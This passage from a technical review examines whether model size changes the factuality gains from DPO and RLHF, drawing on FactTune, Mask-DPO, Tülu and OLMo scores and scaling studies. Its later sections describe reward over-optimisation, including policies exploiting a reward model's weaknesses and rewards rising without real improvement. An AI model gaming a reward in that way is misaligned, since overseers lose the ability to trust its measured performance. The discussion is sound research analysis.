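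Standard DPO can also add errors in a large model. In their 70B experiments, training on general preference pairs raised the average number of wrong facts per biography from 26.8 to 35.0. It also raised the number of correct facts from 21.1 to 24.6, because the answers became about a fifth longer. DPO on factuality pairs alone reduced the wrong facts to 23.9 and the correct ones to 19.8. These results can't be compared directly with those at 7B, because the small model was trained only on biographies and the large one on a wide range of instructions.

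Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, addressed a weakness in both methods. The better of two biographies may still contain false sentences, and ordinary DPO makes those more likely. Their method splits the log-probability of each answer by sentence and omits from the loss false sentences in the preferred answer and true ones in the rejected answer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 8,000 questions, sampling 32 answers to each from the model itself, and also reran Tian and colleagues' method, FactTune, on the same model.

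| Facts per biography | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Fall in wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactTune, Llama-1 7B | 13.8 → 14.8 | 12.2 → 3.8 | 69% |
| FactTune, Llama-2 7B | 12.2 → 17.1 | 5.2 → 2.0 | 61% |
| FLAME pilot, Llama-2 7B | 13.4 → 15.4 | 21.8 → 20.7 | 5% |
| FLAME, factuality pairs only, Llama-2 70B | 21.1 → 19.8 | 26.8 → 23.9 | 11% |
| FactTune, Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8 → 15.9 | 31.6 → 24.0 | 24% |
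| Mask-DPO, Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8 → 12.2 | 31.6 → 15.2 | 52% |

The experiments in the second and third rows use the same 7B model and the same basic idea, yet wrong facts fell by 61% in one and 5% in the other. One likely reason is that Tian and colleagues chose well-known people as subjects, while FLAME's test included obscure ones. FLAME's SFT model also made four times as many errors to start with. Because results can differ this much at a fixed model size, it is unsafe to infer a size trend by comparing separate papers.

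### A trained 8B model and an untrained 70B model

Gu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-70B, without Mask-DPO training, on the biographies, and its factuality score was 40.5%. Mask-DPO raised the 8B model's score from 30.3% to 39.4%, close to that of a model nearly nine times its size.

The trained 8B model matched the 70B model's accuracy but stated fewer correct facts per biography, 12 compared with 24. It had also stated more correct facts before training. It reached the larger model's accuracy mainly by leaving out claims that were likely to be wrong. That is an improvement for readers who want to avoid false statements, but the small model is still less informative than the large one.

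The comparison also doesn't show which size gains more from training, because Gu and colleagues did not train the 70B model. If Mask-DPO also halved the 70B model's wrong facts, the difference between the two models would reappear. Gu and colleagues list the lack of other model sizes as a limitation.

On questions similar to the training data, the trained 8B model appeared to beat the 70B one by a wide margin, 77.5% to 53.4%. But the model that graded these answers had also labelled the training sentences. By its grades, training removed 56% of the 8B model's errors. With FActScore's grader, which checks separate facts instead of whole sentences, the reduction was 8%, and the trained model's lead over the 70B one narrowed to 25.6% against 21.9%. F-DPO's main test has the same weakness because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the answers, so F-DPO's largest reductions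 may be smaller with an independent judge.

Gu and colleagues then tested whether training had brought out knowledge the model already had. They sampled many answers to each question and kept the most accurate. With 16 tries, the untrained 8B model scored 73%, slightly above the trained model's 71% with one try. The untrained model could already produce answers as accurate as the trained model's typical ones, which fits the theory that training mainly makes such answers more likely. The researchers preferred the explanation that training had changed the model's stored knowledge, because the trained model still led by 94% to 81% when both had 256 tries. But the score is a percentage of sentences, so a model that had learned to leave out doubtful claims would also keep its lead. Repeating the experiment at several sizes, with counts of correct facts as well as percentages, would show whether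 larger models have more accurate answers to bring out.

Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026), in *TUR-DPO*, fully fine-tuned a 7B and an 8B model. Their method breaks each answer into a small graph of claims, checks the claims and how they support each other, and gives less weight to preference pairs where this analysis is unstable. On open-ended factual questions, the score rose from 38.5% after SFT to 41.8% with standard DPO and 45.1% with TUR-DPO. In a smaller human evaluation, the two preference methods differed by only 0.7 points.

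Abas and colleagues also sorted 100 errors from each dataset by type. Invented names and other entities made up 18% of the errors after SFT, 16% after standard DPO and 13% after TUR-DPO. But the share of formatting mistakes rose from 13% to 41%, which lowers the other shares, so the model may not have invented fewer entities. They expect the method to work in larger models because the computation needed to build the graphs does not depend on the number of parameters. This does not show how large the gain would be at 13B to 70B, which they left for future work.

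## Before-and-after scores from openly released model series

Few researchers can afford to train a 70B model just to compare it with an 8B one, but the Allen Institute for AI has published scores for its chat models of up to 405B parameters after SFT and again after DPO. The scores suggest that DPO on general preference data raises TruthfulQA results more in larger models but does little for recall of obscure facts at most sizes.

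The institute has released four such series. Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 start from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models, while OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 start from the institute's own. Every series except Tülu 2 adds reinforcement learning after DPO, mostly on tasks with answers that software can check, such as maths problems.

### Scores after SFT and after DPO

The scores below come from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The TruthfulQA scores are for MC2, so "error" here means the share of probability the model gives to false answers. Olmo 3 has an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which writes out its reasoning first.

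| Test | Model | After SFT | After DPO | Absolute gain (points) | Relative error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Tülu 3 8B | 46.8% | 56.1% | 9.3 | 17.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Tülu 3 70B | 55.7% | 67.9% | 12.2 | 27.5% |
| TruthfulQA | OLMo 2 1B | 42.1% | 46.4% | 4.3 | 7.4% |
| TruthfulQA | OLMo 2 7B | 48.6% | 56.0% | 7.4 | 14.4% |
| TruthfulQA | OLMo 2 13B | 57.1% | 63.9% | 6.8 | 15.9% |
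| TruthfulQA | OLMo 2 32B | 61.3% | 73.5% | 12.2 | 31.5% |
| PopQA | Tülu 3 8B | 29.3% | 29.3% | 0.0 | 0.0% |
| PopQA | Tülu 3 70B | 48.6% | 46.3% | −2.3 | −4.5% |
| PopQA | Tülu 3 405B | 55.7% | 55.4% | −0.3 | −0.7% |
| PopQA | OLMo 2 1B | 12.7% | 12.3% | −0.4 | −0.5% |
| PopQA | OLMo 2 7B | 23.6% | 23.5% | −0.1 | −0.1% |
| PopQA | OLMo 2 13B | 29.4% | 29.0% | −0.4 | −0.6% |
| PopQA | OLMo 2 32B | 35.4% | 36.4% | 1.0 | 1.5% |
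| PopQA | Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 16.5% | 20.7% | 4.2 | 5.0% |
| PopQA | Olmo 3 Instruct 32B | 23.7% | 28.5% | 4.8 | 6.3% |
| PopQA | Olmo 3 Think 7B | 20.8% | 24.7% | 3.9 | 4.9% |
| PopQA | Olmo 3 Think 32B | 33.1% | 37.0% | 3.9 | 5.8% |
| SimpleQA with web search | Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 74.2% | 79.8% | 5.6 | 21.7% |
| SimpleQA with web search | Olmo 3 Instruct 32B | 82.3% | 85.3% | 3.0 | 16.9% |

Some before-and-after pairs are missing. Lambert and colleagues could not run TruthfulQA on the 405B model because their software did not return the probabilities the benchmark needs. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues dropped benchmarks they considered saturated or noisy, and TruthfulQA is not in the new set.

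Tülu 2 has no before-and-after score pairs. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) leaves out TruthfulQA scores after DPO because the preference dataset, UltraFeedback, included prompts from the benchmark. This is unfortunate because Tülu 2 used the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes at 7B, 13B and 70B, making it the best-controlled comparison of the four.

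Before DPO, SFT raised the share of written answers that were both true and informative from 27% to 50% at 7B, from 31% to 56% at 13B and from 38% to 62% at 70B. The gain was about 24 points at every size, so the relative error reduction grew slightly with model size, from 32% to 39%. Two other tables in the same paper list the 7B model at 41% after SFT, probably a copying error, since a 7B model trained on the institute's older data has exactly that score.

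### Larger gains on TruthfulQA in larger models

In OLMo 2, the relative error reduction on TruthfulQA rose with each increase in model size, from 7% at 1B to 32% at 32B. It was also greater at the larger of the two Tülu 3 sizes. If size made no difference, this pattern would appear in both series by chance about one time in 48.

The other measures show a similar trend. The absolute gain was almost three times as large at 32B as at 1B, a difference of 7.9 points. This exceeds the margin of error, which is about 6.6 points even if we treat the scores before and after DPO as independent samples of 817 questions. The change in log-odds rose from 0.17 to 0.56 in OLMo 2 and from 0.37 to 0.52 in Tülu 3. However, the results for the 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models are hard to distinguish, so much of the trend depends on the smallest and largest models.

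Differences in starting error do not explain the trend. Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B began DPO with similar error rates, 44% and 43%, but the 70B model gained 12.2 points and the 13B model 6.8. The two models come from different families, so size may not be the only reason for the gap.

Most of the gain remained after the final stage of training, reinforcement learning. The six models in the TruthfulQA rows then scored between 1.1 points lower and 2.3 points higher than after DPO. The biggest rise was in OLMo 2 1B, which this stage trained on maths and on following precise instructions, so TruthfulQA scores can improve without any training on facts.

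DPO can raise a model's MC2 score by making it more careful about which kind of claim it favours. A larger model is more likely to know that a popular misconception is false, so the same shift towards careful answers would help it more. This would make the model more truthful without increasing the number of facts it can recall.

There is little sign that the larger models' confidence is also better founded. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tested OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 checkpoints on five question sets, including TruthfulQA and PopQA. They mainly measured, instead of accuracy, whether a model's stated confidence was influenced more by training texts about the subject of the question or by texts that merely resembled the request for a confidence level. Texts about the subject had more influence 1.42 times as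 often as they had less in the finished OLMo 2 7B, but only 0.78 times as often in the 13B model. Post-training also had opposite effects in different models. These figures are estimates based on gradient similarity, and a comparison of two sizes cannot establish a trend.

### Little change in recall of rare facts

DPO barely changed the PopQA scores of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3. With 14,000 questions, a change of about one point is within the margin of error. Only Tülu 3 70B changed by clearly more than that, falling 2.3 points, and it also had one of the two biggest gains on TruthfulQA. Before DPO, both scores rose with model size within each series, but DPO raised TruthfulQA scores without a similar rise in PopQA scores.

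PopQA scores did not rise at 70B or 405B, even though models of these sizes store many facts about obscure subjects. This is evidence against the theory that larger models gain more from general preference pairs because they have more unstated facts to bring out. Factuality-labelled pairs might still bring out such facts, because they reward the correct answer directly.

General knowledge changed little in Tülu 2 as well. DPO changed MMLU scores by +0.3 points at 7B, −0.1 at 13B and +0.5 at 70B.

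Olmo 3 is the exception, with PopQA gains of 3.9 to 4.8 points after DPO. The gains were similar at 7B and 32B, so they do not suggest that size matters much. Most of the gains disappeared during reinforcement learning. The 7B Instruct model fell to 14.1% and the 32B Think model to 31.9%, both below their scores before DPO. The 32B Instruct model kept 1.3 of its 4.8 points, while the 7B Think model kept most of its gain and finished at 23.7%.

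The changes in the 7B Instruct model's score probably reflect changes in how it answers. DPO is unlikely to have taught it hundreds of new facts that reinforcement learning on maths, code, instructions and chat then erased. PopQA accepts any answer that contains the right name, so a model can raise its score by writing longer answers that mention several candidates. Ettinger and colleagues note that preference training often makes answers longer, because the preferred answers in the data tend to be longer. A model can also raise its score by guessing where it used to decline, since PopQA gives no credit for declining.

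The test format may have made such changes easier to see. The OLMo 2 models and the 8B and 70B Tülu 3 models received 15 worked examples before each PopQA question, and the 405B Tülu 3 model received three, which showed them what a suitable answer looks like. The Olmo 3 models received none, so their usual style mattered more. But the format probably doesn't fully explain the changes. When Ettinger and colleagues tested the finished OLMo 2 models in the Olmo 3 format, the 7B model scored 2.3 points higher than in the original report and the 32B model scored 0.3 points lower.

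The preference pairs were different too. For Olmo 3 Think, the preferred answer came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. The preferred answer was probably more accurate in most pairs that involved facts, so this data may resemble factuality-labelled data more than ordinary preference data does. The Instruct models trained on similar pairs and on others that GPT-4.1 had judged.

Comparing the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 gives results that fit the theory better. The Instruct models start from the Think models after SFT, so they should have stored many of the same facts. After each version's SFT, the Think model scored higher on PopQA than the Instruct model, by 4.3 points at 7B and 9.4 points at 32B. Written reasoning apparently helped the larger model recall more, as Calderon and colleagues found in Gemma 3. DPO raised the 7B Instruct model to the 7B Think model's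 pre-DPO score, but closed only about half the gap at 32B. The larger Instruct model therefore seems to have stored more facts that it did not state, but DPO did not bring out many more of them than in the smaller model.

The SimpleQA results show the opposite size trend, with the 7B Instruct model gaining more than the 32B model on both measures. These models could search the web and read the pages they found. The finished 7B model answered 79% of the questions correctly with those tools and only 3.3% without them, so the test mainly measures searching and reading. Those skills are closer to the faithful summarising in *TrueBrief* than to recall, and small models also had the largest absolute gain in *TrueBrief*.

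### Differences in training between sizes

These series complement the experiments with low-rank adapters. The institute used full fine-tuning and much larger preference datasets, with about 367,000 prompts for OLMo 2 7B, compared with the 45,000 pairs that Chaduvula and colleagues used. The data also cover the mix of chat, maths, code and safety requests that developers train on in practice. The Tülu 3 scores extend to 405B, while the F-DPO experiments stopped at 14B.

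The drawback is that the institute was trying to build good models at each size, not to isolate the effect of size. The learning rates are the clearest example. Walsh and colleagues chose the best rate for each OLMo 2 model from 7B upwards:

| OLMo 2 | DPO learning rate | Gain on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| 13B | 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.8 points |
| 7B | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 points |
| 32B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 12.2 points |

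The gains rank in the same order as the learning rates. A higher rate moves the model further from its starting point, so the 32B model might have gained less at the 13B model's rate. The 7B model did best at the highest of the five rates the team tried in its final search, so an even higher rate might have worked better. For the 32B model, the team tried rates up to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. With only three models, the match could be a coincidence, but it means the OLMo 2 trend is not clear evidence that size affects the gains.

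The preference pairs also changed with size. Tülu 3 used a separate mix of preference data for each of its three sizes. The OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 teams both included answers from the SFT models they were about to train, so each size was trained on different answers. Using these answers is realistic and reduces the risk of training a small model on facts that only a large one has learned. But larger models also write better answers, so the contrast between preferred and rejected answers may vary with size.

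The SFT data also differed between model sizes. The 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models were trained on 939,000 prompts, and the 1B and 32B models on a filtered set of 866,000. The filtering removed some incorrect maths solutions and some examples that seemed to make models invent their training cutoff date. The smallest and largest models in the OLMo 2 trend therefore share an SFT dataset that the middle sizes did not use.

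Finally, the developers used test scores to choose which checkpoints to keep. Lambert and colleagues held back some tests until the end, but they used TruthfulQA and PopQA during development. Choosing the best of several runs tends to overstate the gain, and the bias grows with the number of runs. The effect on any single test is probably small, because the choice depended mainly on an average. At 32B, for example, TruthfulQA contributed 1.2 points of OLMo 2's average gain of 7.1 points over ten tests. The Olmo 3 team also read the answers and judged their quality when choosing checkpoints.

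None of the series had factual accuracy as its main target, but the preference data gave it some weight. For OLMo 2, GPT-4o rated each answer for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following, and the answer with the highest average became the preferred one. A false answer could still win if it did well on the other three, but truthful answers had an advantage. This may be one reason DPO raised TruthfulQA scores in these series, whereas standard DPO lowered the score of Qwen2.5-14B in Chaduvula and colleagues' experiments.

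The institute has released the SFT checkpoints, preference data and training code for OLMo 2. Other researchers could therefore train all four sizes on the same preference pairs, try the same range of learning rates on each, and see whether the larger models still gain more.

### Changing only the training data

The choice of training data can matter as much as model size. Ivison and colleagues trained the same Llama 2 base models on different SFT datasets, which allows a direct test of the data's effect. The older mix had 490,000 examples and the newer one 326,000. They also trained a 7B model only on ShareGPT, a component of both mixes made up of chatbot conversations that users shared online.

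| SFT data | TruthfulQA, 7B | TruthfulQA, 13B | TruthfulQA, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older mix | 40.8% | 45.3% | 57.9% |
| Newer mix | 50.2% | 55.8% | 62.2% |
| ShareGPT only | 54.1% | not tested | not tested |

At 7B, the scores differ by up to 13.3 points, more than any TruthfulQA gain from DPO in OLMo 2 or Tülu 3. The newer mix improved the score by 9 to 11 points in the two smaller models but by only 4 points at 70B. The scores are for written answers, so they are not directly comparable with MC2, but they show that a 7B model trained on well-chosen data can come close to a 70B model trained on a less suitable mix.

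The closest comparison of preference data comes from the development of Olmo 3, where Ettinger and colleagues applied DPO to the same 7B checkpoint with several sets of preference pairs. They reported scores on MMLU but not on TruthfulQA or PopQA.

| Preference data | MMLU |
|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 67.6% |
| OLMo 2 pairs | 69.4% |
| Pairs from newer, stronger models | 67.6% |
| The same, with weak models added and the worst answer rejected | 68.5% |
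| Qwen3 32B preferred to Qwen3 0.6B | 68.7% |
| The last two sets combined | 69.4% |

The pairs from newer models did not improve MMLU. Ettinger and colleagues think the answers were too similar in quality because almost all the models that wrote them were good. Deliberately including worse answers restored part of the gain. Changing only the preference data moved the result by 1.8 points. In OLMo 2, DPO changed MMLU by −0.3 points at 7B and +1.9 at 32B, a gap of 2.2 points. The choice of pairs could therefore produce most of a difference that a reader might attribute to model size.

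DPO changed TruthfulQA scores more than MMLU scores in every OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 model that has both, though only slightly more in OLMo 2 1B. TruthfulQA is therefore probably at least as sensitive to preference data as MMLU. When each model has its own preference pairs, a 5-point difference between two models' TruthfulQA gains, such as that between OLMo 2 7B and 32B, is weak evidence about the effect of size.

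## Scaling studies of preference training in general

The studies usually cited on the general effect of model size disagree with each other. Work at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2021 and 2022 suggested that larger models benefit more from training on human preferences, but a 2024 study of models with up to 200B parameters found that they benefit less. The early work included tests of truthfulness, while the 2024 study mainly tested reasoning in mathematics, programming and science.

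### Early results on truthfulness

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested seven model sizes from 13M to 52B parameters. They prompted the models instead of training them on preferences. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. They also trained versions to behave as if the prompt were there, which they called context distillation. Context distillation slightly improved the largest models' scores on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. On programming tests, the prompt lowered the smaller models' scores and raised those of the 13B and 52B models.

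A prompt made of TruthfulQA examples raised TruthfulQA scores much more than the invented conversations did. A few examples add little knowledge, so the models probably already contained many of the answers.

Askell and colleagues also compared ways of training a model to judge text. Learning from comparisons worked much better than imitating good examples when the data ranked answers by quality, and its advantage tended to grow with model size. The two methods performed about equally when the data had only two labels, such as code that passes or fails its tests. Labels for factual correctness are also usually binary, so the growing advantage seen with quality rankings may not appear with them. However, the two-label tasks covered code, ethics and word prediction, not facts about the world.

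Ouyang and colleagues applied RLHF to GPT-3 at 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters. They used the same 6B reward model for all three, which makes the sizes easier to compare. The table shows the share of written TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative, as judged by models trained for grading. "Error" means any other answer.

| | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 19.3% | 18.6% | 25.1% |
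| After SFT | 26.7% | 25.3% | 27.1% |
| After RLHF | 52.4% | 57.4% | 75.2% |
| Absolute gain over SFT | 25.7 points | 32.1 points | 48.1 points |
| Relative error reduction over SFT | 35% | 43% | 66% |

The SFT scores are within 2 points of each other, so differences in starting error can't explain the trend, though the RLHF models started from a shorter SFT run than the one in the table. Better tuning of the largest model is also unlikely to explain it, because the researchers could try only two learning rates at 175B.

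The scores above come from a prompt with six example questions and answers, and the trend reverses when an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless certain is added. With that instruction, the share of true and informative answers after RLHF was 78.9% at 1.3B, 70.4% at 6B and 58.8% at 175B, and the gains over SFT were 50.1, 38.5 and 38.2 points. The 175B model still gave the most true answers overall, 94.4% compared with 80.7% at 1.3B, but more than a third of its answers were true and uninformative, compared with 2% of the 1.3B model's. This is apparently because the large model abstained as instructed much more often than the small one.

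Ouyang and colleagues also trained a version that mixed ordinary pretraining text into RLHF to protect the model's other abilities. With the original prompt, the 1.3B model then gave true answers 29.7% of the time, slightly below GPT-3's 31.2%. In the 175B model, the share rose from 28.4% to 71.2%. Lin and colleagues noted in a later addition to their TruthfulQA paper that truthfulness rose with size again among the largest InstructGPT and Anthropic models.

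### The alignment tax

Preference training can damage abilities it does not target, an effect researchers call the alignment tax. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured it at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using seven model sizes from 13M to 52B parameters. They averaged scores on seven tests of knowledge, language and common sense. Without worked examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the average in small models and raised it at 13B and 52B. With worked examples, the two largest models scored about the same as before RLHF.

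RLHF also improved large models' scores on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, and the gain grew with model size. Large models generally improved on other tasks too, except on TriviaQA, where a model must supply the answer to a trivia question itself. In the Allen Institute's released models, DPO similarly raised TruthfulQA scores more in larger models but mostly left recall of obscure facts unchanged.

Two features of the experiment may have exaggerated the effect of model size. First, almost all the preference data came from conversations with 52B models, so the preference models that supplied the reward had seen little text like a small model's answers. Bai and colleagues raised this possibility and also found small models harder to train stably. Second, they listed the answer options explicitly in multiple-choice questions, which tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

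OpenAI's results show that larger models do not always lose fewer points from RLHF. The models were tested with worked examples in the prompt on SQuADv2, a reading test in which the passage does not always contain the answer. RLHF without pretraining text lowered the score by 10.8 points at 1.3B, 10.0 at 6B and 17.8 at 175B. SFT alone had lowered the 175B model's score by only 3.9 points, so most of its loss seems to have come from RLHF. When pretraining text was mixed in, the changes were only −0.5, +1.5 and +0.2 points. The training recipe therefore mattered more than model size on this task, which is close to a test of faithfulness.

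### A smaller gain at 200B than at 9B

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) provide the main evidence that larger models gain less, in *Does RLHF Scale?* They trained GLM-family models of 9B to about 200B parameters with the same reward model and training strategy. They averaged the gains on MATH, LiveCodeBench and GPQA, which test mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. With a 32B reward model, the average gain fell from 4.4 points at 9B to 1.9 at 200B.

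Hou and colleagues suggest that errors in the reward model limit what RLHF can achieve, but the larger models may also have had less room to improve. The 9B model averaged 32.3% on the three tests after SFT, and RLHF removed about 6.5% of its errors. The researchers do not report starting scores for the larger models. For the 200B model's gain of 1.9 points to match the 9B model's relative error reduction, it would have to have started at about 71%, or at about 88% to match the change in log-odds. Both figures seem high for a 2024 model on these tests, so limited headroom probably explains only part of the fall in gains.

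Two results give some support to the researchers' explanation. With four sampled answers per prompt, replacing a 9B reward model with a 32B one raised the 9B policy's gain from 2.8 to 4.5 points. Rewards also kept rising during training after most test scores had levelled off, which suggests that the policy was learning to get higher rewards without improving.

The gain also shrank as the policy grew when the reward model had 200B parameters, so a small reward model can't fully explain the decline. Using the reward models to choose the best of several answers raised scores much more than training did, so the reward models contained useful information that the policy didn't learn from training.

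Reward errors may also matter more when a policy has little headroom. Hou and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt, then subtracted the average reward from each answer's reward and divided by the standard deviation. If a policy gets all four answers to a maths problem right, the remaining differences in reward don't reflect correctness, but dividing by their small standard deviation makes them as large as the difference between right and wrong answers on other problems. This would happen more often with a larger policy because it gets more answers right.

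A fairly simple experiment could test whether errors in a learned reward model cause the gain to fall with model size. It would use maths problems whose answers software can check, so four correct answers to a problem would all receive the same reward and would not change the policy. If the gain still fell with size, reward model errors would not be the cause.

These results provide little evidence about factual recall. Hou and colleagues report scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, only for the 9B policy. That policy scored 71.4% after SFT and between 69.4% and 72.0% after RLHF with the 32B reward model, depending on the algorithm and the number of samples.

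### Over-optimisation

A reward model only approximates what people want. If training continues for long enough, the reward can keep rising while the true quality of the answers falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. To study it, they need to measure how far training has moved the policy $\pi$ from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

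$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

This divergence is the average change in each answer's log probability, taken over answers from the trained policy. It is zero if nothing has changed. In the earlier DPO example, the probability of "Canberra" rose from 0.2 to 0.6 and that of "Sydney" fell from 0.4 to 0.1. If the other answers kept their relative proportions, the divergence is $0.6\log 3 + 0.1\log\frac14 + 0.3\log\frac34$, or 0.43.

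Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6B reward model as a stand-in for human judges and called its score the gold reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these to train smaller reward models of 3M to 3B parameters. They then optimised a 1.2B policy against each small reward model and tracked the gold reward. They did this by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the results:

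$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold reward, $\alpha$ describes the early improvement, and $\beta$ (not the $\beta$ in the DPO loss) describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces that gain. Setting the slope of each formula to zero gives a peak at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The gain at the reinforcement learning peak is $\beta d$.

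The peak is very sensitive to $\beta$ under reinforcement learning. With $\alpha = 1$, for example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the peak gain from 1.8 to 3.1 and the KL divergence at the peak from 20 to 106. In the reinforcement learning experiments, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every reward model, while $\beta$ fell as the reward model grew, so larger reward models allowed more useful training before quality declined.

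Gao and colleagues compared 1.2B and 6B policies and found that the 6B policy gained less gold reward, possibly because it started from a higher score and had less room to improve. Both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the reward they trained on and the gold reward was also about the same. The larger policy did not exploit the reward model more, but a comparison of only two sizes could miss a trend.

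Bai and colleagues found a related pattern early in training, when reward rose roughly in proportion to $d$. For policies of different sizes trained with the same preference model, the lines of reward against $d$ were roughly parallel, so moving a given distance from the starting model increased reward by about the same amount at each size. They speculated that training in this phase mostly concentrates the model on behaviours it already has instead of teaching it new skills.

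DPO has no separate reward model, but it can also over-optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of the $\beta$ parameter for each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence increased, the models' win rate rose and then fell.

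The 1B model started to over-optimise almost immediately. It moved much further from its reference model than the larger models at the same settings and produced worse summaries. The 6.9B model over-optimised less, and hardly at all with IPO. Even so, when its settings allowed large changes, it usually did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. Many small DPO projects run several passes and test only the final model, so they could miss the best checkpoint.

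Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results when GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold reward. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well.

The two studies seem to disagree about policy size, but a DPO policy also acts as a reward model, scoring an answer by how much training has changed that answer's probability. A 1B model trained with DPO is therefore both a small policy and a small reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that small reward models lead to more over-optimisation. This may explain why policy size mattered for DPO but made little difference to over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

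### How much the amount of data limits the gain

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of preference pairs but did not find a clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the true quality of each possible answer comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If training uses at most $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in average quality cannot exceed

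$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They also proved that a suitable choice of comparisons and training can achieve growth of the same order.

The smaller of the two terms sets the ceiling. Extra data can't raise the ceiling if the policy may move only a little. If there are few comparisons, moving the policy further adds nothing and risks over-optimisation. Because of the logarithm, even a large increase in data has a modest effect. With $p$ at 1 and no limit on $K$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only 37%.

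To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues had a 70B reward model label pairs of answers from a 4B Qwen3 model. They trained reward models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B on up to 300,000 labelled pairs and used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest gain closely followed the square root of $\log M$, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99, but for the 0.6B reward model, $\log M$ without the square root fitted almost as well. The pattern also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

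The researchers used the same 4B policy throughout and selected or reweighted its answers instead of training it. The experiment therefore supports the formula for the amount of data but does not test whether larger policies gain more.

### Newer comparisons of policy size

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) covers policies from 0.6B to 8B parameters, all trained with the same reward model, a language model that outputs its verdict as text. When the reward model output only a verdict, larger policies scored higher with a separate learned judge. Larger models usually start at a higher level, so this does not mean they gained more.

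When the reward model reasoned before its verdict, the 8B policy reached the highest peak but began to decline early, after about step 130. The 4B policy peaked at step 320, and the 0.6B and 1.7B policies peaked near the end of the recorded training. The researchers suggest that larger policies may exploit a reward model's weaknesses sooner, but they did not identify the cause. Gao and colleagues' two policies peaked at the same KL divergence, though not necessarily at the same step, so the results are compatible if the 8B policy moved further at each step.

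Such a difference in timing could create a false size trend, because testing every policy at the end of a fixed schedule would understate the 8B policy's best gain more than the 1.7B policy's. Hou and colleagues used the same training strategy at every size, so an early peak may have contributed to the small gain at 200B.

Noisy labels can also cancel the benefit of a larger model. In *ADPO* (2025), standard DPO with heavily noisy labels scored 0.42, 0.44 and 0.42 on small, medium and large test networks. A variant that keeps training closer to the reference model scored 0.52, 0.72 and 0.72. These networks are tiny compared with language models, so the experiment is weak evidence about DPO in models with 1B or 70B parameters.

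The same settings can train models of different sizes to different degrees, as the 1B Pythia model shows. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) examines how well a learning rate and $\beta$ tuned jointly for one model size work at another. Until researchers know how to adjust these settings for model size, a fair comparison requires tuning them separately at each size or reporting results over a range of KL divergences.

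### What applies to factual tasks

Over-optimisation should affect factual training whenever the labels come from a judge that makes mistakes. It may do more damage in small models, partly because of answer length. Rafailov and colleagues found that an answer's length predicted the reward implied by a DPO model much better at 1B than at 2.8B or 6.9B, so the smallest model had relied more on this simple feature of the preference data. If people prefer longer answers, a small model may learn to add detail whether or not the detail is accurate. In Chaduvula and colleagues' experiments, standard DPO raised the hallucination rate on general instructions most in the smallest model, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

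Among Pythia models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between how accurately a model ranked its training pairs and how good its summaries were. A model could likewise learn to rank true answers above false ones without writing more true answers.

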